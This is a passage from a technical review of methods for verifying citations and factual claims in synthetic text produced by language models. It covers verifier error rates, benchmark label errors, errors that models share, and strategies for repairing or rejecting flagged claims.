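Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, the cited sources supported the claims 39% to 77% of the time. Developers have since released successors to most of these, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures don't describe the best current models.

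Several features of the test probably make support look rarer than it was:

- The judge scored a citation as a failure if the source contradicted the sentence, if the fact was absent, or if the judge was uncertain. The 23% to 61% that failed therefore includes an unknown share of unverifiable claims.
- The topic judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each source, or roughly 800 words. The paper gives no length for the support judge. If the same limit applied, any fact further down the page would have counted as absent.
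- The program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. If a writer cites a source only for the last of three sentences, the other two could fail through no fault of the citation.
- The judge assessed each source separately. If one source gave the amount of the Arden Bank fine and another gave the date, a sentence citing both could fail twice.

The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but did not report its error rate. The paper mentions 130 questions, yet every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered about 30. The gap between working links and supported claims is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages and the ranking of the models are uncertain.

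In a second experiment, support fell as the models made more tool calls (searches and similar actions). Between 2 and 150 calls, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of the links still worked. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have too many sources. Longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment didn't separate the two explanations. Onweller and colleagues don't report sample sizes for this experiment, and Claude's percentages at ten calls would fit a sample of only 39 citations.

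Amani and colleagues used a different measure and also found weak support in their chats and newer models. The citation right after a claim supported it for 30% to 46% of claims, counting those with no citation. Other sources cited in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in search results the answer didn't cite. A developer could often repair such a claim by citing the right page.

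### Judges that accept the right topic

A judge can also be too lenient. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and either replaced the cited case or changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations judged whether the cited text supported the sentence. They caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, often because they accepted a page that was on the same subject but didn't support the sentence.

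Catching more of these errors usually meant flagging more valid citations. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and flagged 4.1% of valid citations, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and flagged 34.9%. Telling the models to check the cited page itself raised both rates. Some of the citations the models failed to flag may be correct, since a neighboring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

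### Quotations

Checking a quotation takes only a text search, but the program needs rules for harmless differences. *GRACE* (2026) describes a machine-generated set of questions and answers about Canadian law. Its checking program first looks for an exact match, then ignores spacing and emphasis, and then also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation. Next, it accepts separate fragments if each one appears word for word in the law, because the generator often joined the opening of a provision to one of its subparagraphs. The developers removed any question with a quotation that failed every step.

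Accepting fragments makes sense for legal lists but could let through a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. If a source reads "The authority has not fined Arden Bank", a generator could join "The authority has" and "fined Arden Bank", and both fragments would match. A stricter program could require an ellipsis wherever the generator leaves words out, and send quotations that contain one to a judge.

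Even strong models often change words inside quotation marks. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), models had to copy parents' concerns from interview transcripts. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched word for word. Ignoring punctuation raised the figure to 59.4%. The test used ten interviews, so the percentages are rough.

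### Where the mistakes enter

Research systems often use some models to search and summarize, others to write notes, and an orchestrator to assemble the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors in the reports of three such systems to the step that introduced them. At each step, they compared the model's output only with the material it had received. If the output was faithful to that material and kept the right citations, they moved to the previous step.

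| System | Claims their citations support | Errors that began with the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in the final reports were invented content. Most of the others were missing or incomplete citations for information that the orchestrator had received. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, often made up precise statistics and cited real sources for them. These figures come from 20 questions, and in a check on AI-Q, the automatic labels matched human labels for 76% of the sentences.

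Summaries of a single document were much more reliable than those that combined several. When summarizing one page at a time, MS-Agent made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences and TrajectoryKit in 14.9%. AI-Q made mistakes in 62.0% when it summarized all the results of a search together.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the intermediate notes with passages copied from the sources, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to about 70% with each change. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain either gain.

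Developers can prevent some of these errors by having a program, rather than the generator, write the references. The program stores each source passage with its bibliographic record, the generator marks which passage a sentence relies on, and the program inserts the reference. Every cited work is then real, and its details are as accurate as the stored record, but the generator can still mark the wrong passage or misstate what it contains.

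## How often language-model verifiers are wrong

A single accuracy figure can hide a high miss rate. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims from synthetic documents, and the evidence supports 950 of them:

| | Verifier passes the claim | Verifier rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the claim | 893 correct passes | 57 false flags |
| Evidence doesn't support the claim | 5 misses | 45 correct rejections |

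The verifier's miss rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%, and its false-flag rate is 57 out of 950, or 6%. Its accuracy is 93.8%. A program that passed every claim would be 95% accurate, because 95% of the claims are supported. A developer who compared only accuracy would choose that program, even though its miss rate would be 100%.

Many benchmarks therefore use balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight:

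$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{m + f}{2}$$

Here $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the false-flag rate. The verifier in the table scores 92%, and the program that passes everything scores 50%. But a verifier with a miss rate of 10% and a false-flag rate of 30% gets the same score as one with the rates reversed. A developer needs to know both rates, because misses leave errors in the training data, while false flags lead to sound sentences being discarded or take time to recheck.

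Most of the rates below come from tests that give the verifier the evidence, so they exclude errors caused by a failed search or a mistaken source.

### How verifiers reach a verdict

An entailment classifier is a small model that reads a passage and a claim and outputs a score for how likely the claim is to follow from the passage. The claim passes if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. *MiniCheck* describes a well-known classifier of this kind. Existing training examples were simpler than real fact-checking, so its developers used GPT-4 to make harder ones in two ways:

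- Start with a claim and split it into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, then writes a document containing all the sentences. Leaving one sentence out produces a similar document that no longer supports the claim.
- Start with a human-written document and divide it into three parts. GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence. The developers then delete sentences from the part one at a time and have GPT-4 judge whether the rest still supports the summary.

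For example, one sentence might say that the Norland authority fined the country's oldest lender, and another that Arden Bank is the country's oldest lender. If either sentence is removed, the document no longer shows that the authority fined Arden Bank. Training on near-identical documents, with and without such a sentence, teaches the classifier to combine sentences and check every part of a claim.

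The developers combined 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset. Their best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. That comparison uses 2024 models and prices, but cost still matters because checking one short biography can take 130 to 205 comparisons between a fact and a document. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained another small classifier on claims that connect several facts in a document, and it outperformed GPT-4o on the same benchmark.

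ANLI distinguishes claims that the text contradicts from claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. MiniCheck merges these two labels into "unsupported", so its output doesn't show whether a rejected claim is contradicted or merely unverifiable.

Developers can also use a general language model as a verifier by prompting it with the claim, the evidence and instructions. Most fact-checking studies do this without training the model for the task, according to *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026). In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues improved nearly every general model they tested by adding nine worked examples to the prompt.

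Reasoning verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this and to explain its verdicts:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for document-claim pairs with known labels.
2. A filter removes examples with wrong verdicts, unhelpful explanations or too little value for other kinds of claim. This cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.
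3. The small model trains on the remaining examples.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct verdicts, the right format, and explanations that lead an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to the correct verdict.

FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 on 12 datasets and GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1, a difference too small to show that FaithLens is more accurate. But checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

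The evidence that reasoning itself helps is mixed. In the same tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.4 with reasoning and 76.8 without it. But reasoning made no difference to the accuracy of a small model that Seo and colleagues trained to answer with or without it. Written explanations can still help a person find the error in a rejected claim. However, FaithLens's reward depends on whether an explanation leads to the right verdict, not on whether it describes how FaithLens reached that verdict.

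### The best current scores

MiniCheck also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that originally combined ten datasets and now has eleven. Language models wrote most of its claims, and people labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by a given document. The test set has 29,320 claims.

As of November 15, 2026, the best verifiers scored just under 80% in balanced accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for a system their company sells. The best score on the public leaderboard was 79.45%, by nimble-v4-max, and the top five published systems were within one point of each other. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, which is too wide to rank these systems reliably.

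GauntletScore puts questions about each claim to three commercial models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the three models and the full system had similar balanced accuracy but made different errors:

| Verifier | Miss rate | False-flag rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 22.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Model A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
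| Model B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| Model C | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |

Model C missed far fewer unsupported claims than model B, although their balanced accuracy differed by less than two points. Hobbs and Hinson would accept missing a few more errors to reduce false flags, because false flags waste experts' time and teach them to ignore the checker. A developer filtering billions of sentences without human reviewers might make the opposite choice.

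Error rates also depend on the kind of text. On summaries of CNN news articles, GauntletScore missed 42% of unsupported claims and flagged 5% of supported ones. On Wikipedia sentences checked against their cited sources, it missed 7% and flagged 29%. In a sample of its Wikipedia errors, it had often rejected fair paraphrases or rejected claims over trivial details. An average over eleven datasets may therefore not apply to synthetic textbooks.

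### Errors in the benchmark labels

All these rates assume that the labels are right. Seo and colleagues tested this on examples from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They first removed claims that were too vague to check or that closely copied the document, which left 1,749. They then looked for bad labels in three steps:

1. Four language models judged each claim and gave their reasons. In about 40% of cases, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
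2. Three language-model judges assessed the reasoning behind those verdicts. They approved it unanimously in 344 cases.
3. The researchers examined these 344 cases by hand, at about four minutes each.

The model disagreed with the human label in 344 cases. The label was wrong in 117 of them (6.7% of the whole sample), and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). Only 68 were clear mistakes by the model. So when a verifier disagrees with a human label and gives a plausible argument, the label is worth rechecking.

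In one ambiguous example, a soccer team is called the "Red Devils" in the claim and "United" in the article. A model that has learned Manchester United's nickname would pass the claim, but an annotator who doesn't know it might not. Other cases depend on rounding, vague wording or missing context.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of verifiers. These are the top five by macro-F1 under the original labels:

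| Verifier | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

The method misses bad labels when all four models make the same mistake as the annotator, because nobody reviews those cases. Each correction also began with a general model's verdict that differed from the label, which may favor general models over specialized ones like MiniCheck. The researchers reduced this risk by confirming corrections themselves and leaving the four models out of the ranking. They also warn that the combined share of about 16% doesn't apply to the full benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the sample.

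Most of the wrong labels marked supported claims as unsupported. After the corrections and removals, the number of unsupported claims fell from 869 to 693, while the number of supported claims rose from 872 to 897. Errors in this direction inflate a verifier's measured miss rate. Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 claims as unsupported, but 100 of them are actually supported. A verifier with true miss and false-flag rates of 10% would wrongly pass 90 of the 900 unsupported claims and correctly pass 90 of the 100 mislabeled ones, so its measured miss rate would be 18%.

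This may explain part of GauntletScore's 42% miss rate on the CNN summaries, which is based on only 57 claims. In the sample that Seo and colleagues took from the same dataset, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 after the review. Reported miss rates may therefore be too high, and label errors can easily account for a difference of one or two points between verifiers. But errors that verifiers and annotators share make the rates too low.

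### Verifiers that flag almost everything

Some models reject nearly everything when a prompt asks them to look for errors. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, tested this with the financial statements of 43 large American companies. Panda made altered versions with one number changed, then asked models whether each set of statements contained an inconsistency. Fourteen model runs were complete, each covering 43 clean sets and 62 altered ones. These are seven of them:

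| Model | Miss rate | False-flag rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.9% | 51.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.5% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 95.3% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 100% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 100% | 59.0% |

Nine of the fourteen runs flagged at least 95% of the clean statements, and seven of the nine flagged every one. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 had the same accuracy, although Maverick missed a third of the errors and GPT-5.5 flagged everything. Newer models weren't always better, since Claude Opus 4.6 flagged every clean set and the older Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none.

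Most of the false flags came from a wrong assumption about what the statements included. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added up cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the stated total current assets of $35.0 billion as wrong. The rest was other assets that the simplified statement didn't list. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false flags, it had found a real numerical difference but wrongly treated it as an error. A verifier of prose could make a similar mistake by treating a source passage as a complete account and rejecting a claim because the passage doesn't mention it. That rejection would be correct if the task were to check whether the claim is faithful to the passage, but not if it were to check whether the claim is true.

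The prompt probably contributed, because it listed relationships to check, including sums that hold only if every item is visible. Panda tried other prompts only on MiniMax M2.5, which still flagged everything. Panda also warns against treating the results as a general ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4 had a perfect score, but the test included only 43 clean cases, so its true false-flag rate could be as high as 8.2%. Some of the altered numbers were also recognizable by their decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, Claude's miss rate rose from 0% to 21%.

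Verifiers of mathematical answers can be more likely to reject a right answer than to pass a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checks used in reinforcement learning. In one test, the model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of right answers and passed only 2.0% of wrong ones. In a different test, on the MATH-500 set of math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones. By contrast, a language-model verifier in that test rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones.

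A verifier's error rate also depends on which model wrote the text. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without an answer key missed 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% from a strong one. A stronger generator might likewise write fewer false claims in prose but make each one harder to catch. A developer who switches to a better generator should therefore measure the verifier's miss rate again.

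The error rates from finance and mathematics don't apply directly to prose. Panda's test requires one verdict on a whole set of statements, so a single false flag makes the verdict wrong. A verifier that compares one claim with one passage has fewer chances to raise a false flag. A math checker often compares a final answer with an answer key, and many of its false flags come from different ways of writing the same number, such as 1/2 and 0.5. A prose checker has to judge whether a source's wording supports a statement, and that question often has no exact answer.

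Developers therefore need to measure both rates on a labeled sample of their own documents. Confirming a low miss rate takes many labels. If a verifier catches all 60 unsupported claims in a sample, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. If one claim in 50 is unsupported, a developer would have to label about 3,000 claims to find those 60. Planting false claims takes less labeling, but planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones a generator makes by accident.

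### Errors that models share

A generator and a verifier are probably more likely to have learned the same error if they are the same model or come from the same family. For example, many web pages repeat the myth that Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school. A generator that learned the myth could put it in a biography, and a related verifier could pass the claim if the evidence includes little about his schooling. Clear contrary evidence should make the verifier less likely to pass the claim, but only if it relies on that evidence instead of its memory.

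*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a question that both get wrong. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers independently and at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. But two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, agreed more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Choosing a verifier from another company is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

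More accurate models also shared more of their errors. A developer who pairs the best available generator with the best available verifier may therefore find that they share more errors than one would expect of models from different companies.

Shared errors limit what a panel of verifiers can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another, conflicts with it or neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs of statements, and the correct label for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as

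$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine models would give nine independent votes. With perfect correlation, they would give one. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed in the main test, they were wrong 9% of the time.

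Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But adjusting for that disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

A second verifier therefore helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. If two verifiers each miss 20% of unsupported claims and a claim must pass both, 4% of unsupported claims would get through if the verifiers' errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.391, about 10% would get through. GauntletScore combines three models from different providers, but in the sample of 2,992 claims, the combined system led model C alone by only 0.37 points, which could be due to chance.

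Agreement between models can still be useful if a developer is willing to reject many supported claims. In the full test, models A and B both confidently labeled 5,911 claims as supported, and 98.7% of those labels were correct. But keeping only these claims would have discarded about three quarters of all the supported claims. In this test, 78% of the claims were supported, and the share of correct labels would be lower in a collection with more unsupported claims.

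CuratorKIT's developers warn about self-preference, where a model scores its own output too leniently. This is a separate problem, because it can occur even when the model has learned nothing false about the claim. Kohli's main test doesn't measure self-preference, because people wrote the statements. Using a different model as the verifier should reduce self-preference, but the two models may still make the same factual errors and misreadings.

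### Claims that are harder to verify

Verifiers tend to be somewhat less accurate when the evidence document is longer. Hobbs and Hinson found that GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for documents under 200 words and 77.4% for those of at least 800 words. Model A's fell from 80.2% to 74.7%. Length may not be the only cause, because the mix of datasets also changes with length.

Verifiers can also miss a single wrong detail in a long summary. In the CNN set, GauntletScore correctly judged 15 claims that model A got wrong. In eight of these, it found a single wrong detail by checking the summary one sentence at a time. This supports splitting long text before verification, at least when most of it is accurate.

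Small verifiers may also have had little training on long documents, since the synthetic documents used to train MiniCheck averaged fewer than 200 words. In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) trained models on claims from documents cut to about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. Longer training documents improved verification, though the gains from this kind of training weren't always consistent. One of their test sets contains financial reports of tens of thousands of words, far longer than most documents in LLM-AggreFact.

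Claims that require several pieces of evidence are also hard for small models to verify. On HoVer, which tests such claims, Seo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 74.9 for the larger version of MiniCheck and 85.3 for o1 with worked examples. Their own small model improved from 75.6 to 81.0 when they added 25,200 training examples that connected facts across documents. FaithLens later reached 82.9, the same as GPT-5.2 in that comparison.

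**Numbers and tables.** The larger MiniCheck scored 59.3 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, while o1 scored 75.1. Simple rules don't solve the problem. GauntletScore's rule compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In the full test, it rejected 29 unsupported claims and 107 supported ones. There were about 3.5 times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, so the rule rejected both at about the same rate, roughly 0.5%, and was no better than chance at telling them apart. A strict comparison can also flag harmless rounding, such as a claim that says 1,000 when the document says 1,000.3.

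**Negation and contradiction.** A missing "not" can reverse a claim while leaving almost every word unchanged. Most of the unsupported examples in MiniCheck's synthetic data come from removing sentences, so they teach the model to notice missing support. Elaraby and Maheswari also trained models on claims that contradict the source, including negated ones. Training on both contradicted and unverifiable claims improved verification more than training on unverifiable claims alone. They report only the effect of the whole mix, so their result doesn't show how often verifiers miss negation.

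Models can also report contradictions that don't exist. In Kohli's main test, when all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", though that label was correct for only 16.5% of the pairs. A developer should be cautious about automatically reversing or correcting a claim just because a verifier labels it contradicted.

**Specialist fields.** Every leading system scores close to 60% balanced accuracy on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts. GauntletScore missed 40.5% of the unsupported claims and rejected 39.5% of the supported ones, so it did only slightly better than guessing. But many of the labels are doubtful. When Seo and colleagues reviewed a sample of 100 ExpertQA claims, they reduced the number labelled unsupported from 50 to 29 and removed 14 claims as ambiguous. On the cleaned sample, GPT-5.2 got a macro-F1 of 82.6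 and FaithLens got 79.6. These scores use a different measure and exclude the ambiguous claims, so the improvement doesn't come from better labels alone.

Technical claims can be easy to verify. On SciFact, where verifiers check scientific claims against research abstracts, o1 scored 93.2 and the larger MiniCheck scored 89.8. The cleaned sample had only 89 claims, but the results suggest that short, clear evidence may matter more than how specialized the subject is.

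**Events after the training cutoff.** The "Red Devils" example shows that verifiers use what they learned in training as well as the supplied evidence, and what they learned can be out of date. A verifier that used only the evidence wouldn't need to know about recent events. If Arden Bank replaces its chief executive after the verifier's training data ends, the verifier might reject the new name despite good evidence, or pass the old one if the evidence is unclear. LLM-AggreFact is a poor test of this problem because its datasets date from 2024 or earlier, so the newest verifiers have probably trained on text about the same events. Its labels are also public, and Hobbs and Hinson note that any system on the leaderboard may have been trained on them. To measure errors on recent events, a developer would need newly labeled claims about events after the verifier's training data ends.

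## Repairing, deleting or rejecting what fails

When a verifier rejects a claim, the developer can correct it, make it vaguer, delete it, regenerate the passage or reject the whole document. Suppose the Arden Bank article puts the fine at $12 million, but the regulator's penalty notice says $1.2 million. Each choice could do some damage:

| Choice | Result | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct it | The fine becomes $1.2 million. | The notice may describe a different fine, and "its largest penalty to date" may now be false. |
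| Make it vaguer | The article says only that the agency fined the bank. | A model trained on it learns less. |
| Delete it | The sentence disappears. | A later mention of "the fine" makes no sense. |
| Regenerate the passage | The generator writes a new paragraph. | The new paragraph may contain new errors. |
| Reject the document | The article disappears. | Every true claim in it is lost. |

The evidence that contradicts a claim may also supply the right answer, but an unverifiable claim has no such evidence. Deleting every unverifiable claim would mostly remove claims about obscure subjects, such as local news, because less evidence exists about them.

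### How many flags are right

Let $p$ be the share of claims that are false, $s$ the share of false claims that the verifier catches, and $f$ its false-flag rate. False claims that pass make up $p(1-s)$ of all claims, and true claims that pass make up $(1-p)(1-f)$. The share of false claims among those that pass is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

A hypothetical document has 500 claims, with $p$ = 5%, $s$ = 80% and $f$ = 10%. Some counts below include half a claim because they are averages over many such documents.

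| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| True claims | 427.5 | 47.5 | 475 |
| Total | 432.5 | 67.5 | 500 |

Filtering lowers the share of false claims from 5% to 1.2%. But only 20 of the 67.5 flags (30%) are correct, because the document has 19 true claims for every false one. Deleting every flagged claim would remove more than two true claims for each false one.

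Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often a verifier was right to reject a claim. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from medical guidelines. They repeated this three times with each of four search settings. The verifier rejected 606 claims. Manual review found that 284 of them (47%) contradicted the guidelines, 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and the rest matched a different source or another version of the guidelines.

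A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. From this review, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were false, or about 452 of 14,274. If so, the verifier caught only 39% of the false claims, and filtering lowered the false share from about 4.9% to 3.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.2% estimate is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%, so the verifier could have caught anywhere from 23% to 75% of the false claims.

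### Correcting a claim from evidence

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described an early method for correcting text after a model has written it:

1. A model writes questions that cover the claims in the text.
2. A search finds a passage for each question.
3. A model checks whether the text and the passage give the same answer.
4. If they disagree, a model edits the text, changing as little as possible.

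On one set of factual answers, RARR raised the share of sentences fully backed by evidence from 35% to 43%, and 90% of the edited answers kept their original intent. An older editor, EFEC, raised the share to 48% but kept the intent of only 16%, often because it shortened a passage to one sentence. RARR also made some true claims false. For example, it changed the network that first aired a TV series from NBC to MeTV because it had found a page advertising reruns. It also tended to keep claims it found no support for.

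*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) connects each claim to all the passages that support or contradict it and estimates the probability that the claim is true. A model then corrects the claims that are probably false and removes the ones it can't verify. This repeats as long as the measured factual precision keeps rising. On a set of explanatory answers, precision rose from 0.78 to 0.97 with one model and from 0.62 to 0.84 with another.

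However, the program that guided the edits also scored the results, so it would have missed the same errors both times. Human reviewers of 30 examples found that FactCorrector had fixed 67% of the incorrect claims but preserved only 61% of the correct ones. These examples had about one incorrect claim for every two correct ones. On history answers that were already about 89% accurate or better, FactCorrector raised precision by 4% at most. Synthetic documents that are mostly accurate may therefore gain little from this kind of repair.

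A verifier's false flags can also lead the editor to introduce errors. Masimov and colleagues let GPT-5.4 rewrite rejected claims up to three times, then traced what happened to each distinct claim:

| Outcome | 59 false claims | 75 true claims, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Left unchanged | 1 | 12 |
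| Still flagged at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

A fifth of the wrongly flagged claims became false. The researchers report that 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, counting only errors that the verifier was still flagging. Each answer had about seven accepted claims. If 3.2% of those were wrong, and the errors were spread evenly, about a fifth of the answers would contain at least one error.

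*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends counting corrections and newly introduced errors separately. A single score after editing can hide cases where the edit made a true claim false.

Even a correct repair can make the text around it wrong. In one of RARR's examples, a passage said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. In an experiment in *From Architecture to Output* (2026), models continued their answers after an early wrong fact had been corrected, and the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different wrong fact helped about as much, so the improvement may have come from rewriting the continuation. Nearly half the answers still had a later error after the correction, so developers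 should recheck the text that follows a repair.

Models can also damage unrelated text if they have to output the whole document again. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models by having them make complex edits and then reverse them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2% for restoring the original after one edit and its reversal, and 73.1% after ten such pairs. Changing one amount is much easier than these edits, and newer models may do better. Still, it is safer to have the model write only the replacement sentence and let a program insert it.

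### Deleting, replacing or making claims vaguer

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. One deleted the failed claims. Another tried to replace each with a sentence from the source, and deleted it if that didn't work. The third tried a rewrite first, then a source sentence, then deletion. A judge model looked for unsupported content in the results:

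| Repair | Text kept | Answers judged to have unsupported content | Text kept in answers that people had marked as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Deletion | 64% | 54% | 75% |
| Source sentences | 75% | 62% | 87% |
| Rewriting | 80% | 65% | 90% |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content but also the most text. Even with rewriting, 1,642 of the 3,014 failed claims were deleted because no replacement passed the checks. Only about 40% of the verifier's flags matched errors that people had marked, which helps explain why 83.5% of the clean answers were edited.

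The judge was also unreliable. Before any repair, it found unsupported content in 74% of the answers that people had marked as clean. Two other judges ranked the three repairs in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Keeping more text isn't always better. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu.

Making a claim less specific can preserve the part that is reliable. For example, "The agency fined Arden Bank $12 million in March 2024" might become "The agency fined Arden Bank in 2024". In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models rate their confidence in each claim and write progressively less specific versions of the doubtful ones. The method picks the most specific version that meets a confidence threshold, and a model then combines the chosen claims into a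 new text. Averaged over different amounts of retained information, the error rate was up to 36% lower than when doubtful claims were deleted.

The models rated their own confidence, so they could still be confident about a common myth. A developer could use the verifier's evidence instead. Making a claim vaguer also doesn't help if its central point is false. If the agency never fined the bank, the sentence is still false without the amount and the month. Wrongly flagged claims lose detail for no benefit, as happened to 17 of the 75 in the heart disease test.

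### Regenerating a passage

A generator can also write a failed passage again. If a sample's score was close to the threshold, the system built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues first tries again with less randomness. If the score was far below, it first prompts the generator to rely strictly on the source. It makes at most five extra model calls per sample.

With the largest generator, this method recovered 72.7% of rejected samples, compared with 34.6% for repeating the original prompt. The method also produced 53% more accepted samples than discarding every failure.

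Some of the extra samples may have passed only because the verifier got more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a generator keeps repeating a false claim in different words, and the verifier has an independent 20% chance of missing it each time. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is

$$1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$$

A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and giving the final version to a different verifier. The same measures help with a repair loop that continues until the verifier stops flagging problems.

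### Rejecting whole documents

Rejecting every document that has a flag would remove nearly all long ones, because each claim adds another chance of a false flag. With a false-flag rate of 10%, practically no entirely true documents with 500 claims would survive. With a rate of 1%, only 0.7% of them would ($0.99^{500}$).

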